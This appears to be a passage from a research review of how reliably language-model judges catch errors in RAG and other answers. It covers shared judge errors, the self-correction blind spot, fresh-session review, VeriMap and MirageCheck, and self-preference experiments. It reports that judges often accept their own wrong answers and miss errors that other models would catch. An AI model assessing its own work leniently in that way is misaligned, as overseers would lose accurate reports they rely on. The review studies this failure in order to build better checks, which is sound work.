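Sampling one judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, drew several verdicts from the same model on a test that asked it to choose the better of two responses, and found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

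Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model in a panel fails on the same problem. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Voting cannot produce the right answer to these problems, because none of the models gave it. Comparing the answers could still reveal an error, since the models may have failed in different ways.

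### When the passages are in view

Most of these surveys test what models know or how they reason, whereas a RAG checker is given the relevant text. The text should prevent mistakes that come from gaps or misconceptions in the models' training, but different models may still misread it in the same way.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested three models on questions about familiar words that a document uses with a special meaning. Without the definition, the models often gave the same wrong answer each time they were asked. Supplying the definition fixed most errors on synthetic questions but only about half of those on real contracts.

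In Gorbett and colleagues' data sets, models given supporting text did not clearly share fewer errors. The average error correlation was 0.23 on BoolQ, where models had a passage, and 0.43 on film reviews, where they had the review. It was 0.19 and 0.36 on two sets of claims without any supporting text. These tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a passage. Kohli's judges had all the evidence they needed in the two sentences they were given, but their errors were still strongly correlated.

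*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the survey closest to RAG checking. It includes 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The judges included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a Perplexity "decision model", which returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. These two judges got the same 4% of the RAGTruth responses wrong. On tasks without a source, they were both wrong on 6% to 8% of items testing facts and 11% to 13% of items testing logic or instruction-following.

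This looks like evidence that passages reduce shared error, but the two judges had opposite habits.

| On RAGTruth | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity model |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (943 responses with a hallucination) | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| False alarm rate (1,732 responses without one) | 28.8% | 3.2% |

At these rates, both judges could be wrong on at most about 111 responses, made up of the 56 hallucinated ones that GPT-6 Sol passed and the 55 sound ones that the Perplexity model flagged. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about 33. Liu and colleagues report an overlap of 13% of all responses that either judge got wrong, or about 104 responses. By this calculation, which is not in their paper, the judges shared nearly every error they could have.

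The Perplexity model must therefore have passed at least about four in five of the hallucinated responses that GPT-6 Sol passed, although it passed fewer than a third of hallucinated responses overall. As a second checker, it would have caught few of the responses GPT-6 Sol missed. Some of those misses may be labelling errors, and others are probably hard to spot, since the Perplexity model caught 96% of responses with three or more marked passages but only 57% of those with one. Both models also read the response before giving a verdict, so a plausible sentence may have biased both verdicts. A count of joint errors can't distinguish that bias from a shared misreading of the source.

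## Experiments that hide the answer or its history from the checker

Counting the errors that two judges share can't show whether the answer swayed them or whether both misread the source. An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping the error the same and changing what a single checker sees. Suppose the generator writes $8.4 million where the passage says $4.8 million. The experimenter could give the checker the finished answer without the conversation that led to it, or present the model's own answer as somebody else's. In both cases the checker still reads "$8.4 million" and could anchor on it. Only isolated checking, which hides the figure itself, removes that possibility.

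These manipulations often overlap. For example, moving an answer to a new conversation removes both the history and the clearest sign that the model wrote the answer.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on identical errors in two positions. Each error was placed either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered with a new reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted error was "The answer is 3". The model stopped when this text was in its own reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the text was in the user's message.

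Tsui calls the gap between the two positions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

On average, the models corrected 64.5% fewer errors in their own replies than when the same errors appeared in users' messages. At that rate, a model that corrects 90 of 100 errors in users' messages would correct about 32 of them in its own replies. The gap appeared on trivial questions, on school mathematics with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and on harder mathematics with errors that language models had actually made. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

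| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. This cut the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error stayed visible and still appeared to be the model's own. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Evidently the models could correct most of these errors but didn't start doing so without the added word. The prompt didn't ask them to check anything, whichever position the error was in. A RAG judge's prompt does ask for a check, so the judge may already get much of the benefit of "Wait".

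Changing the apparent author helps less with errors that models make naturally than with planted ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught, because a model may recognise an error without correcting it. Planted errors are easier to recognise, partly because the model reading them might never have made them.

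### Why the blind spot arises

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five collections of example conversations used to fine-tune models, at least half of the examples contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two other collections, which come from reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Existing reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure does not describe them well.

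The model's activations also differ depending on whether an error is in its own reply or in the user's message. Tsui averaged this difference for two small models to get a direction in each model's activations. Subtracting that direction while Llama processed an error in its own reply raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 2% to 26%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in another way.

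Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They let a matrix J_t describe how a small change in the model's internal state at one step alters its state at the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives

F = J_1 · J_2 · … · J_T

The spectral radius ρ of F, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when F acts on it repeatedly. According to their theorem, the blind spot arises exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists in the model's later states and distorts its judgment. A word such as "Wait" should work when its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

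This account has serious problems. The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and a user's error as ordinary input text. In Tsui's experiment, both were ordinary text that the experimenter had written in advance, so the theory doesn't explain the gap. The derivation of the threshold also contradicts itself, because its steps require the word's effect to be below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) but its conclusion requires the effect to be above that value. Finally, the threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, which is the only case in which the theory predicts a blind spot.

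Petrova and Vejsiu's reported data are also inconsistent. They give an unaided blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but the rates they list for the four individual models average 36%. Tsui's fine-tuning result is better evidence about what causes the blind spot.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the common advice to open a new chat before asking a model to review its work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, for 150 errors in all. The same model then reviewed all 30 documents under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found):

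F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Document only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | Document and full conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Document and original prompt | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Document, full conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

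The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It didn't do significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the planted errors. The difference from the fresh session that included the original request was borderline (p = 0.057). These results support doing a second review in a new session, but they don't show that a new session is better for the first review.

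These figures come from Song's corrected version. The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that those findings were unedited model output, so Song excluded the run. Including it would have made the comparison with a single self-review significant (p = 0.043). The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs.

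Claude also reviewed in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones, and the scoring program compared all the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors. The language difference could have raised or lowered the scores, which further complicates the comparison.

Both a fresh session and a single self-review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so the conversation history can explain only a small part of the failure. Most RAG checkers already run as a separate call without the generator's conversation, so Song's result matters mainly for systems that ask the generator to recheck its answer in the same chat.

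### Hiding whose answer it is

Deleting the words "your answer" from a prompt probably changes little. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge actions as safer and more correct when they believe they took those actions themselves. The effect was very weak when the prompt only stated who the author was, but much stronger when the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier turns.

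A model can also seem lenient towards itself simply because its own errors are hard for it to detect. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers in a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,929 of the questions, they then replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o and introduced each as "the candidate's answer".

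| Wrong answer shown | Share Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own error | 59% |
| Plausible planted answer | 31% |
| Planted answer on the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated planted answer | 2% |

The two rows cover different questions, so the drop from 59% to 31% is not clear evidence of self-preference. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the planted answers cover all questions, including the roughly three quarters it could answer. When Gemma replaced a planted answer, its new answer was correct in 83% to 89% of cases, compared with about a third when it replaced one of its own errors.

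Suppose Gemma accepted plausible planted answers at the same 59% rate on the quarter of questions it couldn't answer. By a rough calculation, it would then have to accept only about 22% of them on the other questions to reach 31% overall. The whole gap could therefore come from whether Gemma could answer the questions, without any bias towards its own answers.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made a fairer comparison. Their audit, VeriMap, tested six open-weight vision-language models on five data sets of questions about medical images. Every model judged its own wrong answers and those of the other five, without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

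The analysis adjusted for some judges being more lenient overall and for some models' errors being more convincing. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, shows why the second adjustment matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at its worst when checking its own solutions for errors, but GPT-5 was also at its worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply have been harder to spot.

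After these adjustments, all six judges in Jin and colleagues' study still favoured their own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the author's name doesn't show why a model favors its own answers, because a model that misreads a scan once will tend to misread it again. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10 points more often. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that a general preference for their own text isn't the whole explanation. Even the gap for correct answers isn't clear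 evidence of self-preference, because a judge that reaches the same answer again would also favor its own correct answers.

Familiar wording may also contribute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when they assigned the text a higher probability, although that probability is also higher for text that is predictable to any model.

### Solving again with the answer hidden

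In the standard VeriMap check, a model judged whether its own earlier answer was correct. It received the image, the question and the answer in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation and without being told that it had written the answer. The models still accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues then hid the answer too. The same model answered the question again from the image, and a separate step compared the two answers. On a sample of questions that the models had got wrong, the second attempt gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, which is an estimate of the repeat probability.

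In a second scoring of 1,503 such errors, 76% of the new attempts repeated the error, 16% gave a different or unresolved error, and 8% were correct. Comparing the new answers with the originals would therefore catch about a quarter of the errors, two thirds of them only because the model made a different error.

The table compares this method with the standard check and two others, using results averaged over the five data sets. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published balanced accuracies and false acceptance rates. The standard check's false acceptance rate is slightly higher in the table than the 71.0% that Jin and colleagues report as their main result.

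| Method | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the answer | 73% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Answer hidden, question solved again | 90% | 5% | 52.6% |
| Image findings first, then the answer | 59% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 61.2% |

The models accepted more wrong answers when they solved the question again than when they judged the visible answer. This was a hard test of isolated checking because the same model received the same image and question. Jin and colleagues also had the models solve each question nine times at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output. A check based on agreement among these attempts accepted 99.6% of wrong answers. Using a different model or rewording the question might repeat fewer errors.

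Even this version had some value as an additional check. On one data set, requiring an answer to pass both the ordinary judge and a comparison with a new solution lowered the false acceptance rate from 72% to 65% but raised the false alarm rate from 15% to 19%.

The judges' verdicts also depended little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other one from the same data set, the judges still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones. Some of the replacement images may have shown the same condition, which would have raised both figures. Marking the relevant region on the original image didn't measurably help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

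### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, tests the specific point on which two answers differ. It rechecks only answers that the ordinary judge accepted, and every step uses the same model in a fresh context. In an invented example, the model has said that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that the X-ray shows a collapsed lung.
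2. In the step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that separates them, such as whether the lung markings reach the chest wall.
3. In Measure, the model sees the image and the new question but neither answer, and it records what the image shows.
4. In Bind, the model sees that record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the record supports. The original acceptance stands only if it picks pneumonia.

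The second answer helps define the test but doesn't count as a vote. On two of the data sets, using it as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%, while choosing by the recorded evidence raised accuracy to 64.3% and cut the false acceptance rate from 63% to 48%. The description doesn't explain where the contrast comes from when the second attempt repeats the first answer, as it usually does.

MirageCheck rejected 38% of correct answers and needed about nine model calls per answer. The extra rejections don't explain the whole gain, because balanced accuracy also rose. MirageCheck improved on the best alternative in 23 of 30 combinations of model and data set. On the hardest data set, MedXpert-QA, its balanced accuracy was 51.75%, slightly below the ordinary judge's.

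Jin and colleagues also used the ordinary judge in a loop, sending its verdict and explanation back to the generator for up to five rounds. Depending on the data set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the judge, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Adding MirageCheck to the same loop prevented the damage but barely improved accuracy, which finished at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that led to at least one false acceptance fell from 88% to 43%.

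### Anchoring or the same misreading

VeriMap suggests that repeated misreading caused most of the failures on medical images. When the model couldn't see its earlier answer, it repeated about three quarters of its errors. Judges that saw the answer missed 71% of the errors, a slightly smaller share. Overall, seeing the answer didn't make the judges miss more errors than solving the question again would have. It may have helped them a little, though they also rejected more correct answers.

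Anchoring still occurred. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which the model Phi-4 had accepted its first answer but given a different one when it solved the question again. When they presented the second answer as the proposal, Phi-4 accepted that too in 187 cases. In the 68 pairs where one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both 63 times. A fixed misreading of the image can't explain this, because it would support at most one of two opposite answers. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because Phi-4 had already contradicted itself in all of these cases.

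MirageCheck measures the effect of a visible answer more directly. When Jin and colleagues showed the model both competing answers during Measure, the false acceptance rate rose by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing during Bind which answer was the original added 1.1 points, which could be chance. Both changes affected only the 361 cases that reached these steps, so the effect within those cases must have been larger than the average over all answers.

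The two causes can also act on the same error. A judge may misread a scan and also be swayed by an answer that agrees with the misreading. Removing only one of these influences would then leave the error in place, so the failures can't be divided neatly into percentages for anchoring and misreading.

Kumaran and colleagues found signs that the verdict may be largely settled by the time a judge has read the answer. They trained a simple classifier on Gemma's activations at the line break straight after the answer, before the instruction to verify. Given one of Gemma's errors that it would later flag and one that it would accept, the classifier identified which was which 96% of the time. The verdict thus seems to depend heavily on how well the answer fits the question given Gemma's existing knowledge, with little checking afterwards. If so, a flaw in that knowledge that produced a wrong answer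 would also make the answer look right.

These experiments suggest that models miss their own natural errors more because of shared misreading or missing knowledge than because of anchoring. Tsui's results fit this, since around nine in ten natural errors remained after the apparent author changed, although the models could still see the wrong text and may have anchored on it. Anchoring could matter more for errors that the checker would otherwise catch easily, because it can do little harm where the checker would probably fail anyway.

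### From images and code to passages

VeriMap probably overstates how often a checker would repeat an error when reading clear text. Its models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and used evidence poorly even when they received it in words. In one small test, Jin and colleagues gave them the coordinate that determined whether a region was in the left or right half of an image, and only 60% of their readable verdicts were correct. A capable model that reads "Revenue was $4.8 million" should rarely report $8.4 million. The repeat probability for such errors should therefore be low, and hiding the answer should work well.

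False acceptance rates in VeriMap were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones, so the difficulty of the evidence appears to matter a great deal. Rates may also be higher on harder text passages, such as broken tables.

The experiment closest to RAG, by Kumaran and colleagues, used MNLI, a sentence-pair task also given to Kohli's judges. Gemma labelled each pair and then checked its own label with both sentences in view. When one sentence followed from or contradicted the other, Gemma endorsed nearly all of its labels, leaving too little variation to analyse. Many of those labels were presumably right, but seeing the text evidently didn't make Gemma much more critical.

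Song's low detection rates are less relevant because the reviewers had to find an unknown number of errors without a reference text. A RAG checker usually has the easier task of comparing one claim with a supplied passage. Song's data don't show whether a fresh session helps more or less in that task.

MirageCheck's central idea could carry over to text more easily than its numerical results. If an isolated checker is given the question "What was the revenue?", it may read the wrong column of the badly scanned revenue table again. The question "Which year is at the head of each column?" directs it to the evidence needed to choose between $4.8 million and $8.4 million, without revealing either figure.

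In both MARCH and Chain-of-Verification, an earlier text procedure, a model also answers checking questions without seeing the original answer. Jin and colleagues note that Chain-of-Verification doesn't require those questions to isolate the point on which competing answers differ. They tested their own version only on images.

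## Experiments that change who wrote the answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and reported that model judges may prefer their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked this self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. Such results are hard to interpret because a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better.

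Experimenters can avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one. But a judge that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They compared how often a judge chose a wrong answer over a better one when it had written the wrong answer itself and when another model had. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

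That remainder varied between models. On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers 6.5 points less often than for other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout voted for its own 6.5 points more often. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured their own wrong answers by 19 and 23 points. The findings held when Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers equivalent to the judge's own, though the estimates were less precise. Repeating the same mistake therefore probably doesn't explain all of the remainder.

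### Choosing passages in simulated RAG

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested whether self-preference persists in RAG. They took 1,000 real search questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, along with human-written passages that answered them. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B reword the passages, and they made further versions containing false answers.

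The models first rated single passages from 1 to 5. When prompted to judge general quality, both rated their own versions above the human ones. When prompted to judge how well a passage suited the question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference. LLaMA still rated its own passages higher, by 0.56 points on Natural Questions (up from 0.24) and 0.23 on MS MARCO (down from 0.37).

Next, each model answered questions from a pair of passages. When both contained the right answer, neither model consistently favoured its own passage. When the human passage was true and the model's own was false, the models relied on the true one 67% to 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that RAG showed no significant self-preference overall. Passage order mattered more. GPT-3.5 relied on the first passage in over 70% of cases.

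Self-preference rose when both passages were false. In those pairs on Natural Questions, LLaMA chose its own passage over GPT-3.5's 68% of the time, compared with 48% across all pairs in which both were true or both were false. This might matter for a system that retrieves text written by language models. It is weaker evidence about checkers, because the models in this experiment chose between passages and didn't have to decide whether an answer agreed with the evidence.

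### One planted contradiction per question

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested the checking step itself. Their procedure had four steps.

1. For each of 300 questions, a language model picked one fact on which the answer depended. It then rewrote every passage that stated the fact, so that all of them supported a false version.
2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages, producing 897 usable answers.
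3. GPT-5.4, this time with full knowledge of the alterations, labelled whether each answer had adopted the false version.
4. The same three models judged the answers against the original passages, without knowing about the alterations. This gave 2,683 verdicts.

One question was how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, influenced attendance in 2024. The original passage reported a 48% rise, and the altered one gave 35%. GPT-5.4 read the altered version and answered 35%. Its answer was faithful to the altered passage but contradicted the original passages, which the judges received. Gemini also answered 35%, but when it later judged its own answer, it flagged the error and pointed to the 48% in the source.

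For every answer, Selvam and Ghosh compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the verdicts of the other two models. They scored a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, then subtracted the average of the two outside verdicts from the model's own. If GPT and Gemini pass an answer that GPT wrote and Grok flags it, the score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. All three models judge the same text, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

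The main analysis used the 275 questions whose alterations passed five validation checks. On answers that had adopted the false version, the average score was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so judges caught errors in their own answers about as often as outside judges did. Outside judges missed about 17% of these errors. Even at the upper end of the interval, a model would miss only about 19% of the errors in its own answers.

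The table shows the share of planted errors that each judge caught.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 85% | 91% |

When judging their own answers, GPT and Grok each scored nearly 4 points lower than the outside judges, and Gemini scored 6 points higher. Gemini caught more errors than the other two in every column, which raises its score on its own answers and makes GPT and Grok look lenient on theirs, as if they preferred their own work. These effects roughly cancel in the overall average because the three generators contributed similar numbers of wrong answers. Adjusting the table's figures for each judge's strictness and for how hard each generator's errors were to catch puts every judge within one point of its expected score on its own answers.

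### The 4.3-point gap

Selvam and Ghosh did find a difference on answers that avoided the planted error. Models flagged their own such answers 4.3 points less often than outside judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). These flags look like false alarms, so models may simply raise fewer false alarms about their own work.

A human reviewer examined 88 verdicts, including 25 of the apparent false alarms. In 22 of the 25, the judge had found a real error other than the planted one. For example, GPT avoided the planted error in a question about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but attributed the effects of a lease-accounting rule to recent SEC changes. The source credited the rule to another body, and Grok flagged the mistake. Of the other three cases, two came from wrong labels and one was unclear. The reviewer found no genuine false alarms.

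The judges were asked to flag any factual error, but the labels recorded only the planted one. Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to this mismatch and conclude that the gap isn't evidence of leniency. The mismatch explains why valid flags counted as false alarms, but not why models raised fewer of them against their own answers. If most of the flags are valid, a model that raises fewer may be missing more real errors. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged cases, but 31 is too few to rule out a shortfall of about 4 in 100.

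Most of the disputed flags (176 of 209) were on refusals to answer or reports of a conflict between passages. A model that judges the evidence insufficient when writing an answer may well do the same when checking one, since most of the text is unchanged. The model would then be repeating an error rather than favouring its own answer.

### Judging links the model has already approved

In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) reported a much larger gap. They worked with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between two things, such as Australia and constitutional monarchy. They deleted some links at random and had language models restore them. Their system, TGComplete, retrieves passages, proposes a link and has the same model check whether the passages support it. If the support is too weak, it leaves the link out.

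When DeepSeek-V3 ran the system and then judged the links it had added, it rated 33.7% of them as strictly supported by the passages. Qwen2.5 7B, used as an outside judge, rated 14.1% of them as strictly supported. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in self-judgment.

Other explanations are possible. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, may have missed real support. Kang and colleagues also describe the outside judge's prompt as stricter than the one inside the system. If the self-judgments used the looser prompt, that could also explain the leniency they found when the roles were reversed, with Qwen running the system and DeepSeek as the outside judge.

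The links had also already passed a check by the same model. Suppose a model checks 100 proposed links, and the passages support 10 of them. It passes 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 unsupported ones. If it checks these 27 again and repeats its verdicts, it will call all of them supported. A second model with the same error rates, but independent errors, would call only about 12 of them supported. This gap arises even though neither model favours its own work.

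Consistent with this explanation, Kang and colleagues found no leniency when Qwen judged links from GoG, an older system in which Qwen also wrote the links but no check filtered them. This is weak evidence, though, because GoG's links rarely had any supporting passage. The outside judge found support for only 2% to 3% of them, so there was little for a lenient judge to approve.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave its own RAG answers slightly higher faithfulness scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers. The comparison included no answers written by Claude, so GPT-5.1 may simply be the more lenient judge overall.

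### Planted and natural errors

Even if the knowledge-graph gap reflects more than prompts and filtering, it can be reconciled with the near-zero effect in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. There, GPT wrote 35% because its passage had been altered to give that figure. When it later judged the answer, its passage gave 48%, and GPT had no prior tendency to read 48 as 35.

Natural errors come from how a particular model reads a particular text, so the same model may well repeat them when it judges the answer, while an outside model is somewhat less likely to. The model would then seem lenient towards its own answers. This may partly explain why the medical-image judges in VeriMap were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

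Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide some support for this explanation. They used natural errors that a program could identify with certainty. Twelve models judged one another's outputs, and the researchers calculated

ratio = (false acceptance rate on the judge's own failures) / (average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' failures)

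A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, where the requirements are simple instructions such as using no commas, most ratios were between 1 and 1.3, and only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge has to work out whether code would pass a test, most ratios were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was about 20.

Misreading a problem the same way twice would produce this difference. A model that misunderstood a programming problem when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when judging the code, whereas any judge can see a stray comma. GPT-5's ratio needs caution because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the denominator is probably very small, and because the numerator and denominator count failures from different sets of outputs.

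Two studies of answers written from documents suggest that the effect is small when the source is ordinary text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three judges assessed long answers by nine models, and models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) had three models check one another's summaries, answers and business descriptions, and none ranked itself the least prone to hallucination.

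Neither study made Selvam and Ghosh's comparison, but both published tables with the numbers needed for it. The last three rows below are calculated from those tables.

| Data | Errors | Answers counted | Extra passes for a judge's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvam and Ghosh | Planted | Wrong ones only | 0.5 points |
| Jacovi and colleagues, public questions | Natural | All | 2.1 points |
| Jacovi and colleagues, private questions | Natural | All | 1.9 points |
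| *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* | Natural | All | 0.4 points |

The 2-point differences could be chance, since each underlying score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. They could also reflect a larger difference in false acceptances, because most of the answers were sound. If 13% of answers are wrong, as in the set that Jacovi and colleagues used to choose their prompts, and all the extra passes went to wrong answers, the false acceptance rate would be about 15 points higher for a judge's own answers. The 0.4-point figure may also understate the effect because those judges saw other models' responses to the same source with human annotations, which could have corrected a misreading.

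Self-preference remains substantial when judges rank whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to specialist medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than outside judges did, and all eight favoured their own. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect. Shared mistakes could contribute to the effect here too.

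### Stronger generators make errors harder to catch

A generator's strength can matter more than whether the same model is also the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They compared wrong solutions only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that strong generators' errors didn't come only from the hardest problems.

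Nearly every checker caught a smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B is from the same family as the checker, which may have widened the gap, but checkers from other families showed the same trend.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kind of error each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes visible on the surface, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that classified the errors also found fewer surface errors in stronger generators' solutions.

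A better generator can therefore leave just as many undetected errors. Suppose a weak generator gets 20% of questions wrong and its checker accepts 32% of those errors, as Qwen2.5 72B did with Llama's. Then 6.4% of all answers are undetected errors. If a stronger generator gets only 8% wrong but the checker accepts 83% of its errors, 6.6% of all answers are undetected errors. These problems had no source passages, and a passage should make some errors easier to catch. But a consistent answer built on one misread contract clause could be just as convincing.

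This trend also makes self-preference harder to measure. If a strong model's errors are hard for every judge to catch, the model will seem lenient towards itself in a comparison between its own errors and those of weaker models. This could explain part of GPT-5's very high ratio on LiveCodeBench.

Checkers also worked out their own solutions while reading the proposed one. In 39% of their false alarms on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. An ordinary judge may therefore already do part of what an isolated checker does, although it can see the proposed answer.

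*When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that stronger models are worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other model families. Self-checking may therefore become a worse choice as models improve, even if their preference for their own writing doesn't grow.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

An experiment that separates self-preference from shared misreading would need natural errors from a RAG system, with people labelling every unsupported claim. Several models would write answers from unaltered passages, and each model would judge all the answers. The experimenter would compare verdicts on the same answer, as Selvam and Ghosh did, and add conditions where the two explanations predict different results.

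| Condition | If the judge favours its own writing | If the judge repeats its own misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Error planted through altered passages | More lenient to its own answer | No difference |
| Another model makes the same natural error | Less lenient than to its own answer | Equally lenient |
| Another model rewords the judge's own wrong answer | Leniency falls | Leniency stays the same |

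Each judge would also answer the questions several times from the passages alone, to show how often it repeats each error in the original answers. If shared misreading is the cause, the extra leniency should appear mainly on the errors that the judge repeats. If it also appears on errors that the judge never repeats, the judge's own writing must be influencing its verdicts.

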